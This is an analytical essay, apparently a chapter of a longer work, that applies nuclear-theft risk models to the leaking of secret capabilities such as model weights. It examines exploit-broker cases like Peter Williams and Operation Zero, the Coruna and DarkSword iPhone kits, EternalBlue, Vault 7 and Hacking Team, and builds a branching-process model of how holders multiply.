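### More staff, more potential thieves

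The more people can reach the material at a site, the greater the chance of "a bad apple among them", as Bunn puts it. The same is true of employees who can read a developer's weights. If one person in a thousand would steal given the opportunity (an invented figure), five sites that each give 100 people access together have a 39 per cent chance of employing at least one such person. A single site that gives 500 people access has the same chance, so merging sites reduces this part of the risk only if fewer people end up with access.

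The few attempts that terrorist groups make each year do not include thefts by insiders acting on their own initiative. Bunn notes that insiders carried out or assisted every nuclear theft whose circumstances are known, and thinks the same is very likely true of the others. But terrorists do not appear to have instigated any of the confirmed thefts. The thieves stole first and looked for customers afterwards, and no known case seems to have involved a real buyer.

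This evidence fits Avedon's assumption better than Bunn's. If employees steal when they see an opportunity, the number of thefts should grow with the number of workplaces, or at least with the number of employees who have access. The number of sites would then also affect the black-market route in Bunn's own model, because a group can buy material only if somebody has stolen it. In his example, this route accounts for 6 of the 20 percentage points.

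### What better security achieves

Bunn uses the model to compare policies. If better security halves the success of theft by insiders and outsiders, he finds, the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism falls from 29 to 14 per cent. However, the calculation assumes two further benefits: purchases on the black market succeed 40 per cent less often because there is less stolen material for sale, and each group makes 20 per cent fewer attempts because its prospects are worse. Adding the changes one at a time shows what each contributes (the intermediate figures are recalculated from his inputs):

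| Change | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Theft succeeds half as often | 21% |
| Black-market purchases also succeed 40% less often | 17% |
| Groups also make 20% fewer attempts | 14% |

Halving only the chance that a theft succeeds removes little more than a quarter of the risk. If every site becomes harder to steal from, thieves can still turn to the black market or to a state, and those routes contribute 7 of the original 20 points.

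The article also overstates the benefit of a rival policy, counterterrorism. Bunn considers a case in which it eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 per cent less likely to succeed, and he reports that the ten-year risk falls from 29 to 9.4 per cent. But the calculation starts from the risk per year, 3.4 per cent, instead of the risk per attempt, 5.6 per cent. With the right figure, the ten-year risk is 15 per cent. The two policies are therefore about equally effective in his example, although the printed figures make counterterrorism look much better.

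Bunn warns that attackers could also respond to better security by recruiting more people, buying better weapons or developing new tactics, in which case modest upgrades would achieve less than the model predicts. In 2015 he advised reducing the number of sites and shipments and strengthening security for those that remain. A government with fewer sites can guard each of them better for the same money.

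### The record of thefts and seizures

As of 2005, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, had listed eighteen seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium that the states concerned had confirmed. Bunn adds that there were others states were unwilling to confirm. A decade later Bunn put the number of well-documented seizures at about twenty. Most of the material came from Russia. Many of the seizures were of a few grams, but several involved kilograms. In 1998 Russian authorities stopped a group of insiders trying to steal 18.5 kilograms of HEU, potentially enough for a bomb.

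The IAEA's later figures look lower. According to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, the agency had recorded 290 incidents of trafficking or malicious use since 1993, including 12 that involved enriched uranium and 2 that involved plutonium. A running total can't fall from 18 to 14, so the two counts must cover different things. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* has a separate group for incidents where the reporting state gives too little information to establish whether trafficking took place. Some of the older seizures may be in that group.

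Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives much larger numbers, with 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Most of these incidents have nothing to do with bombs, because the IAEA database also covers radioactive sources from hospitals and industry. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* reports that only 14 per cent of incidents involved nuclear material of any kind, and that nearly 4 per cent of thefts, or roughly 30 cases, had a confirmed link to trafficking.

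The IAEA sees a decline in incidents involving nuclear material, which it associates with better detection, reporting and international cooperation, according to Physics Today. Better detection would normally raise the count, so the decline is mildly encouraging. But reporting is voluntary, as *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) points out, and a state may not report an embarrassing theft.

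Bunn also converts the seizures into a rate. About 300 facilities held HEU or separated plutonium over 25 years, which makes 7,500 facility-years, the nuclear equivalent of holder-years. Twenty seizures come to roughly one theft per 400 facility-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be better than even with 300 facilities and about one in three with 150.

The true rate would be lower if several seizures came from a single theft, and higher if some thefts were never discovered. An average over all countries also describes none of them well, since most of the thefts were in Russia. Bunn doubts that the rate elsewhere was ten times lower, but finds that even that rate would be far too high. He uses a rate per facility, which is the kind of model he criticized in 2006. That is reasonable for opportunistic insiders, but not for a terrorist group choosing among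 all 300 sites.

Meanwhile, there are fewer countries to steal from. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that ranks countries' nuclear security, counted 32 with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012 and 22 in 2020. This count misses reductions within countries that still hold material, such as Japan. In 2014 Japan agreed to send the weapon-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium at one research facility to the United States. Bunn calls this an important step, although Japan would still have some 10 tonnes of separated plutonium at home and 37 tonnes in Europe. The amount removed was small by comparison, but it included some of the material most attractive to terrorists.

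### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Downes and Hobbs think that numerical estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism are misleading. Among the experts they quote, the political scientist John Mueller puts the yearly risk at one in three billion, while Graham Allison, a specialist in nuclear policy, puts it at more than one in two. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a billion, so they can hardly be treated as measurements.

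Part of the gap comes from confusing units. Bunn gives Allison's estimate as over 50 per cent per decade, which is about 7 per cent a year. That still leaves a gap of a factor of 200 million. Downes and Hobbs make a similar mistake with Bunn's model by describing the 30 per cent chance of turning to the black market as yearly. The 30 per cent is the share of attempts that take that route, so the yearly chance for each group is only 9 per cent. The same mistake is easy to make with leaks, where a chance per attempt, per year or per decade can all be written as a bare percentage.

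Multiplying many probabilities together also easily produces extreme results. If a plot has to pass twenty hurdles and has a one-in-two chance at each, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the chance at each hurdle is one in three, it succeeds about once in 3.5 billion. Nobody knows the chance at each hurdle well enough to tell a half from a third. The hurdles are also probably not independent, since a group competent enough to pass the first ten is likely to do well at the rest.

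Downes and Hobbs also make the more basic objection that, whatever numbers are chosen, analysts have too little relevant experience to judge the risk of nuclear terrorism well. Insurers can estimate the risk of road accidents from past accidents, but there has never been a terrorist nuclear explosion. Analysts can rely on their own judgement when data are scarce, but only if they have experience of similar events to calibrate it. Downes and Hobbs use the term "virtual risk" for cases where that experience is too thin, and their standard example is an invasion by hostile aliens.

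They also object that models like Bunn's take terrorists' behaviour as an input when they are meant to predict it. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings became rarer, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and about as many people died. A model with fixed probabilities would have covered only the hijackings. Bunn's estimate for better security is open to this criticism. Its last step, from 17 to 14 per cent, comes from his assumption that groups will make a fifth fewer attempts, and nothing in the model explains that figure.

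In 2015 Bunn offered two sets of inputs, both of which he considered plausible, that gave ten-year risks of 27 per cent and 0.78 per cent. In the pessimistic case, there are six times as many attempts, and a group with the material is 3.5 times as likely to build and detonate a bomb. A group's chance of getting the material is less than twice as high, so most of the difference in risk has little to do with security at nuclear sites.

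The two cases still give similar estimates of how much better security would reduce the risk. If theft by insiders and outsiders succeeded half as often, the pessimistic figure would fall from 27 to 22 per cent and the optimistic one from 0.78 to 0.60 per cent, a reduction of about a fifth or slightly more in each case. This kind of comparison holds even when the total risk is very uncertain, as long as thieves don't change their behaviour in ways that the model leaves out. Downes and Hobbs recommend using models to organise thinking and find out where experts disagree, and they consider Bunn's model influential in that role.

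The total risk still matters for deciding how much to spend. Bunn puts the cost of a terrorist nuclear attack at 4 trillion dollars, so even a 1 per cent risk over ten years means an expected loss of 4 billion dollars a year. If the yearly risk were one in three billion, the expected loss would be about 1,300 dollars a year, and hardly any precaution would be worth its cost. Nobody can settle the disagreement between these risk estimates by refining the model. Similarly, a calculation for a stolen capability with many holders may show which holder to worry about long before it can give a reliable estimate of the chance of public release.

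### From nuclear material to copies

Applied to copies, the nuclear models suggest dividing a holder's leak rate into two parts. Accidents, disloyal employees and decisions to publish arise separately at each holder, and their hazards add up as the number of holders grows. Break-ins by outside thieves depend on how many attempts the thieves make and on how well the weakest holder resists. With A for the number of attempts a year, s for the chance that an attempt on the weakest holder succeeds and ends in publication, and h for each holder's own hazard, the yearly chance of a public release is

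P = 1 − exp(−(A × s + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

For illustration, suppose A is 0.6, s is 0.3, and four holders each have a hazard of 0.03 from internal causes. The chance of a public release is then 26 per cent a year. Adding four equally careful holders raises it to 34 per cent, entirely because of accidents and insiders. If one of the new holders is easier to rob, so that s rises to 0.5, the chance is 42 per cent. Assuming that every new holder attracts additional outside attackers would overestimate the risk.

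The formula assumes that thieves always target the weakest holder, which requires them to know who the holders are. Terrorists could read about research reactors, but the holders of a stolen file have good reason to hide that they have it. This secrecy gives a weak holder some protection against outsiders, but none against its own staff.

Unlike a copied file, uranium is in one place at a time, so in principle an inventory can reveal that some is missing, and police can take it out of circulation by seizing it. In practice this often fails. Some of the seized bomb material came from bulk stocks whose owners had never noticed a loss. For radioactive material in general, Nuclear Engineering International reports that more than 59 per cent of thefts during transport, or roughly 240 out of 400, ended without recovery. With a file, even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing, and seizing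 a computer recovers only the copies on that computer.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until it was exposed in 2004. Investigators later found nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to his associates, including the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers. The Swiss government destroyed the family's files, but copies of some of them then turned up in its own prosecutors' archives. The government had little hope of finding any copies the network's customers had made, since it had lost track of copies in its own offices.

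The designs were less dangerous than stolen material would have been. A 1977 US government study quoted by Bunn concluded that a small group without access to secret literature could possibly design and build a crude bomb if it had the material. A leaked design would save such a group time and mistakes, but the group would still need uranium or plutonium, which it could not make itself and which guards can lock up. Model weights are also hard to make, but someone who steals them can buy the hardware to run them.

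## How hacking tools pass from one holder to the next

The calculations so far mostly take the number of holders as given. The trade in hacking tools shows how that number grows. The most expensive tool is a *zero-day exploit*, code that breaks into a device through a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It can work for years if few people use it, but once the maker patches the flaw, it stops working on updated devices. A holder therefore has a good reason to keep the exploit from the public, but may also be offered a million dollars or more to pass it on privately.

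### Routes to a new holder

The most common route is a sale to a customer. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, writes exploits for the US government and select allies. Surveillance companies also supply other governments this way. A *broker* buys exploits and resells them, and may never attack anyone itself.

Other transfers happen without the holder's consent. An employee can copy a tool and sell it, or a rival intelligence service can break into the computers where the holder stores it. A target can also capture a tool by recording the attack, because at least part of the code has to reach the target's device.

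The route affects what the new holder gets. A buyer normally receives the complete tool, sometimes with technical support. Someone who captures a tool may get only fragments and must be skilled enough to rebuild the rest, so those who acquire tools this way are mostly intelligence services and security companies.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager, had spent most of his career among people who keep hacking tools secret. According to Uren's *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (2025), he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. He then joined one of the firms that later became Trenchant. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and on 24 February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87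 months in prison.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the manager admitted stealing eight "cyber-exploit components" over three years and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. His employer had meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies.

Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* draws on court records to describe the sales. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor, wrote to the broker and agreed a price of about $240,000 for a first exploit. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. In Washington and Sydney, Williams copied files from that network to a portable drive and moved them to his own computer. There he removed anything that pointed to him or his employer,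 then sent the files to the broker. He signed a separate contract for each tool. In one, from December 2023, the broker promised him $2 million, in line with a bounty it had publicly advertised three months earlier.

Trenchant still had all its files, so it discovered the theft only in October 2024, two and a half years after the first contact, when it heard that a foreign broker was offering a component of one of its products for sale. Williams became general manager that month, and the company had him oversee the person who ran the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no intrusion into the network, but it found that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet.

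In June 2025 Williams signed a $500,000 contract to sell another tool, and days later he met the FBI to discuss the theft. *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, confirms that he kept dealing with the broker after agents had interviewed him. He confessed in August, when they confronted him with the evidence.

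### Where the stolen components went

The court papers did not name the broker. On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury identified it as Operation Zero, a St Petersburg firm owned by Sergey Zelenyuk, and imposed sanctions on both. The Treasury's statement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*, adds that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". It does not name the user or give the number of tools.

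Officials have therefore confirmed three holders outside the intended circle: Williams, Operation Zero and one buyer. There may well be more. While the sales continued, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. Zero Day takes this as a possible sign that Operation Zero was reselling his tools. The broker could be the Treasury's unnamed buyer or a fourth holder.

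The Russian government is the obvious candidate for another holder. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates For Theft* (2026) notes that Operation Zero publicly lists it as a customer. But none of the American statements reports that it received these eight components. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said only that the tools "would have allowed Russia to access millions of digital devices". Prosecutors quoted in The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools* thought that foreign hackers had "likely" used the exploits against many victims.

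Operation Zero also had associates with businesses of their own. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), the Treasury's official sanctions list, includes a Dubai company that Zelenyuk set up in December 2024 and a second exploit brokerage, Advance Security Solutions, which Azizjon Mamashoyev founded in 2025. Mamashoyev had previously worked with Operation Zero, as had Oleg Kucherov, whom the Treasury suspects of belonging to the Trickbot ransomware gang. Nobody has shown that either man had the stolen tools. But a close associate with access to a broker's files could copy its tools without the broker's consent and use them to start a rival firm or supply a criminal group.

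Operation Zero advertised that it would sell only to customers from non-NATO countries. That promise does not cover resale by those customers. A South Korean broker meets the condition, since South Korea is not in NATO, but the broker may have made no promise about its own customers.

### What the contracts rewarded

Williams's contracts generally promised him one payment after the buyer checked that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. Under the last contract, he would have received $300,000 at first and $100,000 on each of two later dates. In another case, he agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

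These terms gave both sides a reason to avoid a public release. If an exploit became public, the software's maker would probably patch the flaw, Williams would lose his later payments and the broker would have nothing left to sell. The terms did little to discourage private resale, which was how the broker made its money. A broker can therefore have a low leak rate and still create many new holders, some with much higher leak rates.

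The thief's price was also low compared with the damage. Williams received about $1.3 million of the roughly $4 million his contracts promised, and he admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. The basis for the $35 million figure is unclear, and Williams had originally applied it to at least two of the tools. Trenchant's business depended on its customers being the only ones with the tools. Williams had no such stake, so he was willing to sell them for a small share of their value.

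### Coruna's three users

In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), a team that tracks hackers for Google describes a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones. Over the course of 2025 the team saw three different groups use it:

| When in 2025 | Who used the kit | Whom they attacked | What Google recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | A few selected targets | Parts of one attack |
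| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites | At least three exploits, before the server went offline |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Any iPhone user who visited one of their many fake websites, most of them about finance | The whole kit |

Each new user in the table attacked more people than the one before, and Google recovered more of the code each time. The criminals carelessly installed a debugging version in one place, which left all the exploits readable along with their internal code names. Google learned from it that the developers had probably called the kit Coruna. The surveillance company's customer had used the kit in highly targeted operations, while the criminals used it to steal cryptocurrency, with add-on modules that contained messages in Chinese.

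Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the path between these users "unclear", but thinks the kit's spread points to an active market in second-hand exploits. The debugging version suggests that someone with the developers' files sold the kit or had it stolen, because the target of an ordinary attack would presumably not have received that version. Nobody outside the trade can tell whether the three groups bought the kit from one another, from the surveillance company or from a broker. Google may not have noticed the groups in the order in which they got it.

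"Second-hand" is a fair description, because the kit was already out of date. It works on iPhone software released up to December 2023. In January 2024, Apple fixed the flaw used in the attack that Google saw in February 2025, so owners could have blocked that attack by updating their phones. By then the kit was worth less to an intelligence service with well-protected targets, and keeping it exclusive mattered less. It was still useful to thieves who could attack thousands of people and succeed against those with old software.

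Security companies became holders too. SecurityWeek reports that iVerify also published an analysis of the kit. CyberInsider reports that the Russian company Kaspersky obtained the kit through still-active links mentioned in Google's report. By the end of 2025, Coruna was close to public release, because the criminals' websites sent the code to any iPhone that visited. Only an expert, though, could turn that code into a usable tool. Google warns that several groups now have advanced techniques they can combine with newly found flaws, so patches don't fully undo the kit's spread.

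### Is Coruna connected with Williams?

Press reports and some researchers have linked Coruna to Trenchant and the components Williams sold, but the link remains unproven. If they are right, the two cases form a single chain, from an American contractor through a Russian broker to Russian spies and Chinese thieves.

The evidence for an American origin is fairly good. *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that researchers think the kit may have begun as a US-built capability, and Google found that native English speakers had written its extensive documentation. Kaspersky (2026) compared the code with that of Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign it had discovered in 2023, and concluded that the same author had written the exploits that attack the core of the phone's operating system in both. Russia's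 security service, the FSB, had blamed the 2023 campaign on American intelligence, but Kaspersky's comparison does not show which country the author worked for.

The dates also fit, since Coruna includes exploits for software from late 2023, when Williams was midway through his sales. A broker with Russian state customers would explain how a suspected Russian group got an apparently American kit. However, Google doesn't name the kit's maker, and the Justice Department, the Treasury and the State Department don't mention Coruna in their statements on Williams. He sold eight components, fewer than the 23 exploits in Coruna. The first user that Google saw was the customer of a surveillance company, and no public evidence shows how Operation Zero's stock would have reached that company. An American tool could also have escaped through another thief or an authorized customer.

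### Buckeye and Jian

In two older cases, foreign groups used American tools before anyone released them publicly. Both involve the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a hacking team widely believed to be part of the NSA. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of the Equation Group's tools, which let researchers compare them with code they had already found elsewhere.

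Symantec (2019), in *Buckeye*, found that a Chinese espionage group known as Buckeye or APT3 had used a variant of an Equation Group implant, a program that maintains access to a hacked computer. Buckeye first used it in March 2016, against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium, thirteen months before the Shadow Brokers published their version. The variant differed from the published version, and Buckeye never used the framework that the Equation Group ran its tools from. Symantec therefore suspected that Buckeye had captured some of the code during an Equation Group attack and built its own version. It thought it less likely, but possible, that Buckeye had stolen the code from a poorly secured server or got it from a disloyal insider.

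*The Story of Jian* (Check Point Research, 2021) examines an exploit used by APT31, another Chinese group. Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw in March 2017, after the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin reported an attack. The exploit was thought to be APT31's own work until Check Point found that it was a copy of an Equation Group tool dating from 2013. APT31 made its version, which Check Point named Jian, in 2014 and used it from at least 2015. Check Point concluded from the similarities that APT31 had obtained the original files. The group could have captured them during an Equation Group attack on a Chinese target or on another network that APT31 was monitoring, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own servers.

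Dated attacks and matching code are strong evidence that both groups had the tools early, but the two companies are guessing at how the groups got them. If the groups captured the tools, the Equation Group passed them on by using them against capable opponents, and a strict rule against sharing would not have prevented that.

As far as anyone knows, neither Chinese group published the tools it had. By April 2017 the two groups had used them for a combined total of a little over three years, which is too short to show much about the risk of a leak. Even if each holder had a 30 per cent chance of leaking the tools each year, there would still be about a three in ten chance of no leak in that time.

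### A model in which holders create holders

These cases suggest a model in which holders produce more holders. In its simplest form, each holder, old or new, produces new holders at a rate of b a year and has a hazard h of letting its copy become public. Mathematicians call this a branching process and have used it to model family names and chain reactions.

Let S be the chance that nobody has leaked by time t, starting from one holder. During any short interval, that holder may leak, which ends the secrecy, or may create a second holder. After a transfer there are two independent lines of copies, and both must stay private, which has a chance of S × S. Putting the two possibilities together gives

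dS/dt = bS² − (b + h)S,

and the solution that starts at S = 1 is

S = (b + h) ÷ (b + h·e^((b+h)t)).

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder creates one new holder a year on average and has a hazard of 0.05, so that b = 1 and h = 0.05. After three years,

S = 1.05 ÷ (1 + 0.05 × 23.3) = 0.48,

which leaves a 52 per cent chance of a public release. A single holder with the same hazard that never passed on its copy would have a 14 per cent chance. The gap widens quickly, as the last column of this table shows (the middle column assumes that transfers stop once there are four holders):

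| Years since the theft | One holder, no transfers | Growth up to four holders | Unlimited growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 14% | 32% | 52% |
| 4 | 18% | 44% | 76% |
| 5 | 22% | 54% | 90% |

In the first year, transfers add little to the risk of public release, because most of the new holders have had their copies for only a few months. By the third year, an unlimited chain would have about 20 holders on average.

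In the model, the chance of a release within three years is 52 per cent. Putting that average growth straight into the product rule gives too high a figure, because 19 holder-years at a hazard of 0.05 would mean a 61 per cent chance. The two figures differ because the number of holders varies so much between runs. In some runs the thief shares nothing for two years and the risk stays small, while in others there are so many holders that a leak is nearly certain and a few more make no difference.

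When copies spread this fast, better security does little to delay a leak. A single holder with a hazard of 0.05 reaches an even chance of a leak after 14 years, and one ten times as careful reaches it after 139. With b = 1, the chance is even after 2.9 years, or 5.3 years if every holder is ten times as careful.

Over five years, halving the transfer rate cuts the risk of public release from 90 to 57 per cent, while halving every holder's hazard cuts it only to 80. In the first year, halving the hazard reduces the risk more, because there are still few transfers to prevent.

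### Estimating the transfer rate

Coruna went from one known user in February 2025 to three by the end of the year. If growth was steady, each holder led to about 1.3 new ones a year. In the Williams case, confirmed outside holders rose from one to three in roughly three years, a rate of about 0.4. An illustrative value of 1 lies between the two, but neither case measures the rate well.

Hidden holders would make both figures too low. The way the cases came to light makes them too high, because a tool that is passed on is more likely to be noticed. Google noticed Coruna because several groups were using it, and Trenchant learned of its loss because a broker was offering its product. A thief who never passed a tool on would not appear in such records. Hagen objected that Grimes estimated the leak rate only from secrets that came out, and the same objection applies to the transfer rate here.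 The Williams figure also combines eight components that he sold on different dates, and their new holders may not all have received the same ones.

### Where the model breaks down

The model's worst assumption is that all holders are equally willing to share. An intelligence service that relies on a zero-day exploit wants nobody else to use it, because every extra user makes it more likely that a victim will notice and the software's maker will patch the flaw. Its transfer rate may be close to zero, unless its targets capture the exploit. A broker makes money by passing tools on, though it can charge more for a tool if it promises not to sell it to many others. The Record notes that Operation Zero offered researchers millions for exclusive vulnerabilities.

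Suppose that only the broker makes transfers, one a year on average, and its customers use their copies without passing them on. The number of holders then grows by about one a year instead of multiplying. The chance of a release is 31 per cent after three years instead of 52, and 56 per cent after five years instead of 90. An analyst estimating how fast a tool will spread therefore needs to know how many of its holders are resellers, as well as the total number of holders.

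The spread also slows as buyers run out. Unlimited growth would produce about 150 holders after five years and more than 20,000 after ten, far more than the organisations that could plausibly want and afford a private iPhone exploit. Some offers would go to groups that already have the tool. With a limit of four holders, as in the table, the risk of public release still rises every year, but only because the same holders keep their copies for longer.

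Finally, the rates change as a tool ages. While an exploit works on every phone, its holders guard it and a sale can earn millions. A patch removes much of the reason for secrecy and lowers the price, which attracts buyers who could not have afforded the exploit new. Coruna seems to have followed this course, since all three known users appeared after Apple's January 2024 fix. A constant b would then be too high for the early years and too low for the later ones. Later transfers of a phone exploit also do less harm, as long as people install their updates.

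## How privately held hacking tools became public

Williams and his broker both stood to lose money if a tool became public. The people behind the best-known releases, such as an angry employee or an intruder with political aims, had no such stake.

### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

On 13 August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, whose identity is still unknown, announced an auction of tools from the NSA-linked Equation Group. Bidders had to pay in bitcoin, and losers would get no refund. If the bids reached a million bitcoin, then worth more than $500 million, the sellers promised to publish more files. As a sample, they posted a free archive of tools for breaking into firewalls, the devices that filter traffic into an organisation's network. The manufacturer Cisco confirmed that one of the tools used a flaw it had not known about.

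The auction raised about two bitcoin. The group then offered tools individually, apparently with little success, and in January 2017 it announced it was giving up. On 14 April it published a large set of tools for attacking Windows for free. One of them was EternalBlue, which exploits a flaw in the software that Windows computers use to share files over a network. It lets an attacker take over a computer without its owner clicking on anything, and then use that computer to attack others in the same way.

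According to the Washington Post, the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March, 31 days before the release, but many organisations never installed it.

On 12 May, four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and displaying a ransom demand. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of the hospital and health trusts in England. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread that day by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

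NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion and blamed the Russian military. The patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited had been available for 15 weeks when the attack began. But NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to reach patched computers, so some of the damage would have happened without EternalBlue.

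Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the files. Two people who worked for the NSA, Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, went to prison for taking classified material home, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the group. Reuters reported in 2016 that investigators were also considering whether an NSA operator had mistakenly left tools on a computer outside the agency. The newest files in the first archive dated from 2013. If somebody took the files then, the NSA's tools had an unknown holder for almost three years before the auction.

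### Vault 7 and Joshua Schulte

WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, began releasing files from the CIA's hacking unit on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Prosecutors traced them to Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had built tools for the unit. He had quarrelled with a colleague and with his managers, who took away some of his administrator rights. In April 2016 he used access they had overlooked to restore those rights and copied a backup of the unit's systems. According to prosecutors, he sent it to WikiLeaks about two weeks later.

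One jury failed to agree on the main charges in 2020, and a second convicted him in 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for those crimes and for possessing child abuse images.

WikiLeaks kept the files for about ten months before it published any. The first batch contained 8,761 documents and files, mostly manuals and development notes, and WikiLeaks held back most of the working code. It later released the source code of a few tools, including one for hiding who had written a program. No attack on the scale of WannaCry followed.

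The documents were still useful to attackers, because a manual can show a skilled reader where to look even if the tool itself is never released. Cisco studied the documents and found a flaw affecting more than 300 models of its network switches. An independent researcher then published working attack code before Cisco had a fix.

An internal CIA review, completed in October 2017, found that staff in the unit shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The CIA couldn't determine how much data Schulte had taken, only that it was between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The reviewers added that if a foreign state had received the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known about the loss.

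### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies. On 5 July 2015 an intruder took over its Twitter account and posted a link to about 400 gigabytes of its files. The files included internal email, customer records, the spyware's source code and exploits for unpatched flaws in widely used software.

Someone calling themselves Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and explained the method the following year. The intruder had entered through a previously unknown flaw in a device on the edge of the network and found unencrypted backups, one of which contained an administrator's password. The source code was on a separate network, but an employee who managed both networks kept the passwords for it on his computer, so access to his computer also gave access to the code. Phineas Fisher objected to the sale of spyware to repressive governments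 and wanted to put the company out of business.

Software makers had no warning this time. Within about two days, criminals were using one of the exploits, which targeted Adobe's Flash Player, and Adobe issued a patch on 8 July. That exploit lost most of its value as people updated, but other parts of the release stayed useful for much longer. In 2020 Kaspersky reported that attackers had spied on diplomats and charities using an implant that hid in the software that starts a computer. The implant was built partly from Hacking Team's leaked code.

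### DarkSword

DarkSword, a kit that breaks into iPhones through six flaws, became public while several groups were using it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), which appeared on 18 March, covers three of them:

| First seen by Google | User | Targets | How carefully it guarded the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | UNC6748, an unidentified group | People in Saudi Arabia, through a fake Snapchat site | Disguised some of it, but made mistakes in the part that selects the exploit |
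| Late November 2025 | PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and its customers | People in Turkey and later Malaysia | Encrypted the exploits on their way to the victim |
| December 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites | Left in debugging messages and comments in Russian |

UNC6353 had earlier used Coruna. Google thought it likely that other surveillance companies or hacking groups had DarkSword too.

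By 23 March, five days after Google's article, a copy was on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global* says the person who posted it seems to have captured the attack "in the wild", but gives no source. The code offers some support for this claim. In *Three lessons from DarkSword*, Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) examined the leaked copy for the security company Jamf and found a development version, neither disguised nor encrypted, with many debugging messages and comments in Russian. It worked on iPhone software from version 18.4 to 18.6.2, but not on 18.7.

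Those features closely match what Google saw UNC6353 using, while the other two users had versions that supported 18.7. The leaked copy therefore probably came from the Russian group's attacks, although someone inside the group or close to the developers could also have posted it. An outsider could have captured it just by visiting a hacked website and saving what it sent. PARS Defense's encryption made its own copy harder to capture but did not protect the one UNC6353 was sending to visitors.

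Google's article listed web addresses that the groups had used. The list may have shown the leaker where to look, but no public evidence connects the article to the leak.

Anyone could now download DarkSword. Matthias Frielingsdorf, a co-founder of the security firm iVerify, said the exploits would work "out of the box" (Jungco, 2026, *New 'DarkSword' Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack*). In Jamf's tests, however, the kit succeeded less than half the time, while the industry expects a success rate above 90 per cent. The lower rate would still be good enough for a thief who lures thousands of people to a website, though a spy with one important target would find it hard to accept.

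On 26 March a Russian state group known as TA446 sent emails that apparently led to the kit. One recipient was Leonid Volkov, a Russian opposition politician, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security company Proofpoint had never seen the group target Apple devices before. But SecurityWeek notes that Proofpoint did not see the kit delivered, so the link is only probable.

Censys, a company that scans the internet for servers, reports in *What Is DarkSword?* that at least seven unrelated operators, and probably eight, had DarkSword by the end of July. One, a Chinese-speaking operator, had well over a hundred websites, most of which displayed a fake sign-in page for Amazon's cloud service. In an April scan of 100 websites, Censys had found that several of the kit's files were byte-for-byte identical everywhere, which would not have happened if the operators had written their own versions.

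Apple had patched all six flaws before the leak. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reports that up to a quarter of iPhones were still running iOS 18, the major version that DarkSword attacks. Not all of them were exposed, because updates to iOS 18 fixed five of the six flaws, according to Google. As with EternalBlue, the public release did the most harm to people who had not installed an available patch.

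### Losing a copy and choosing to publish it

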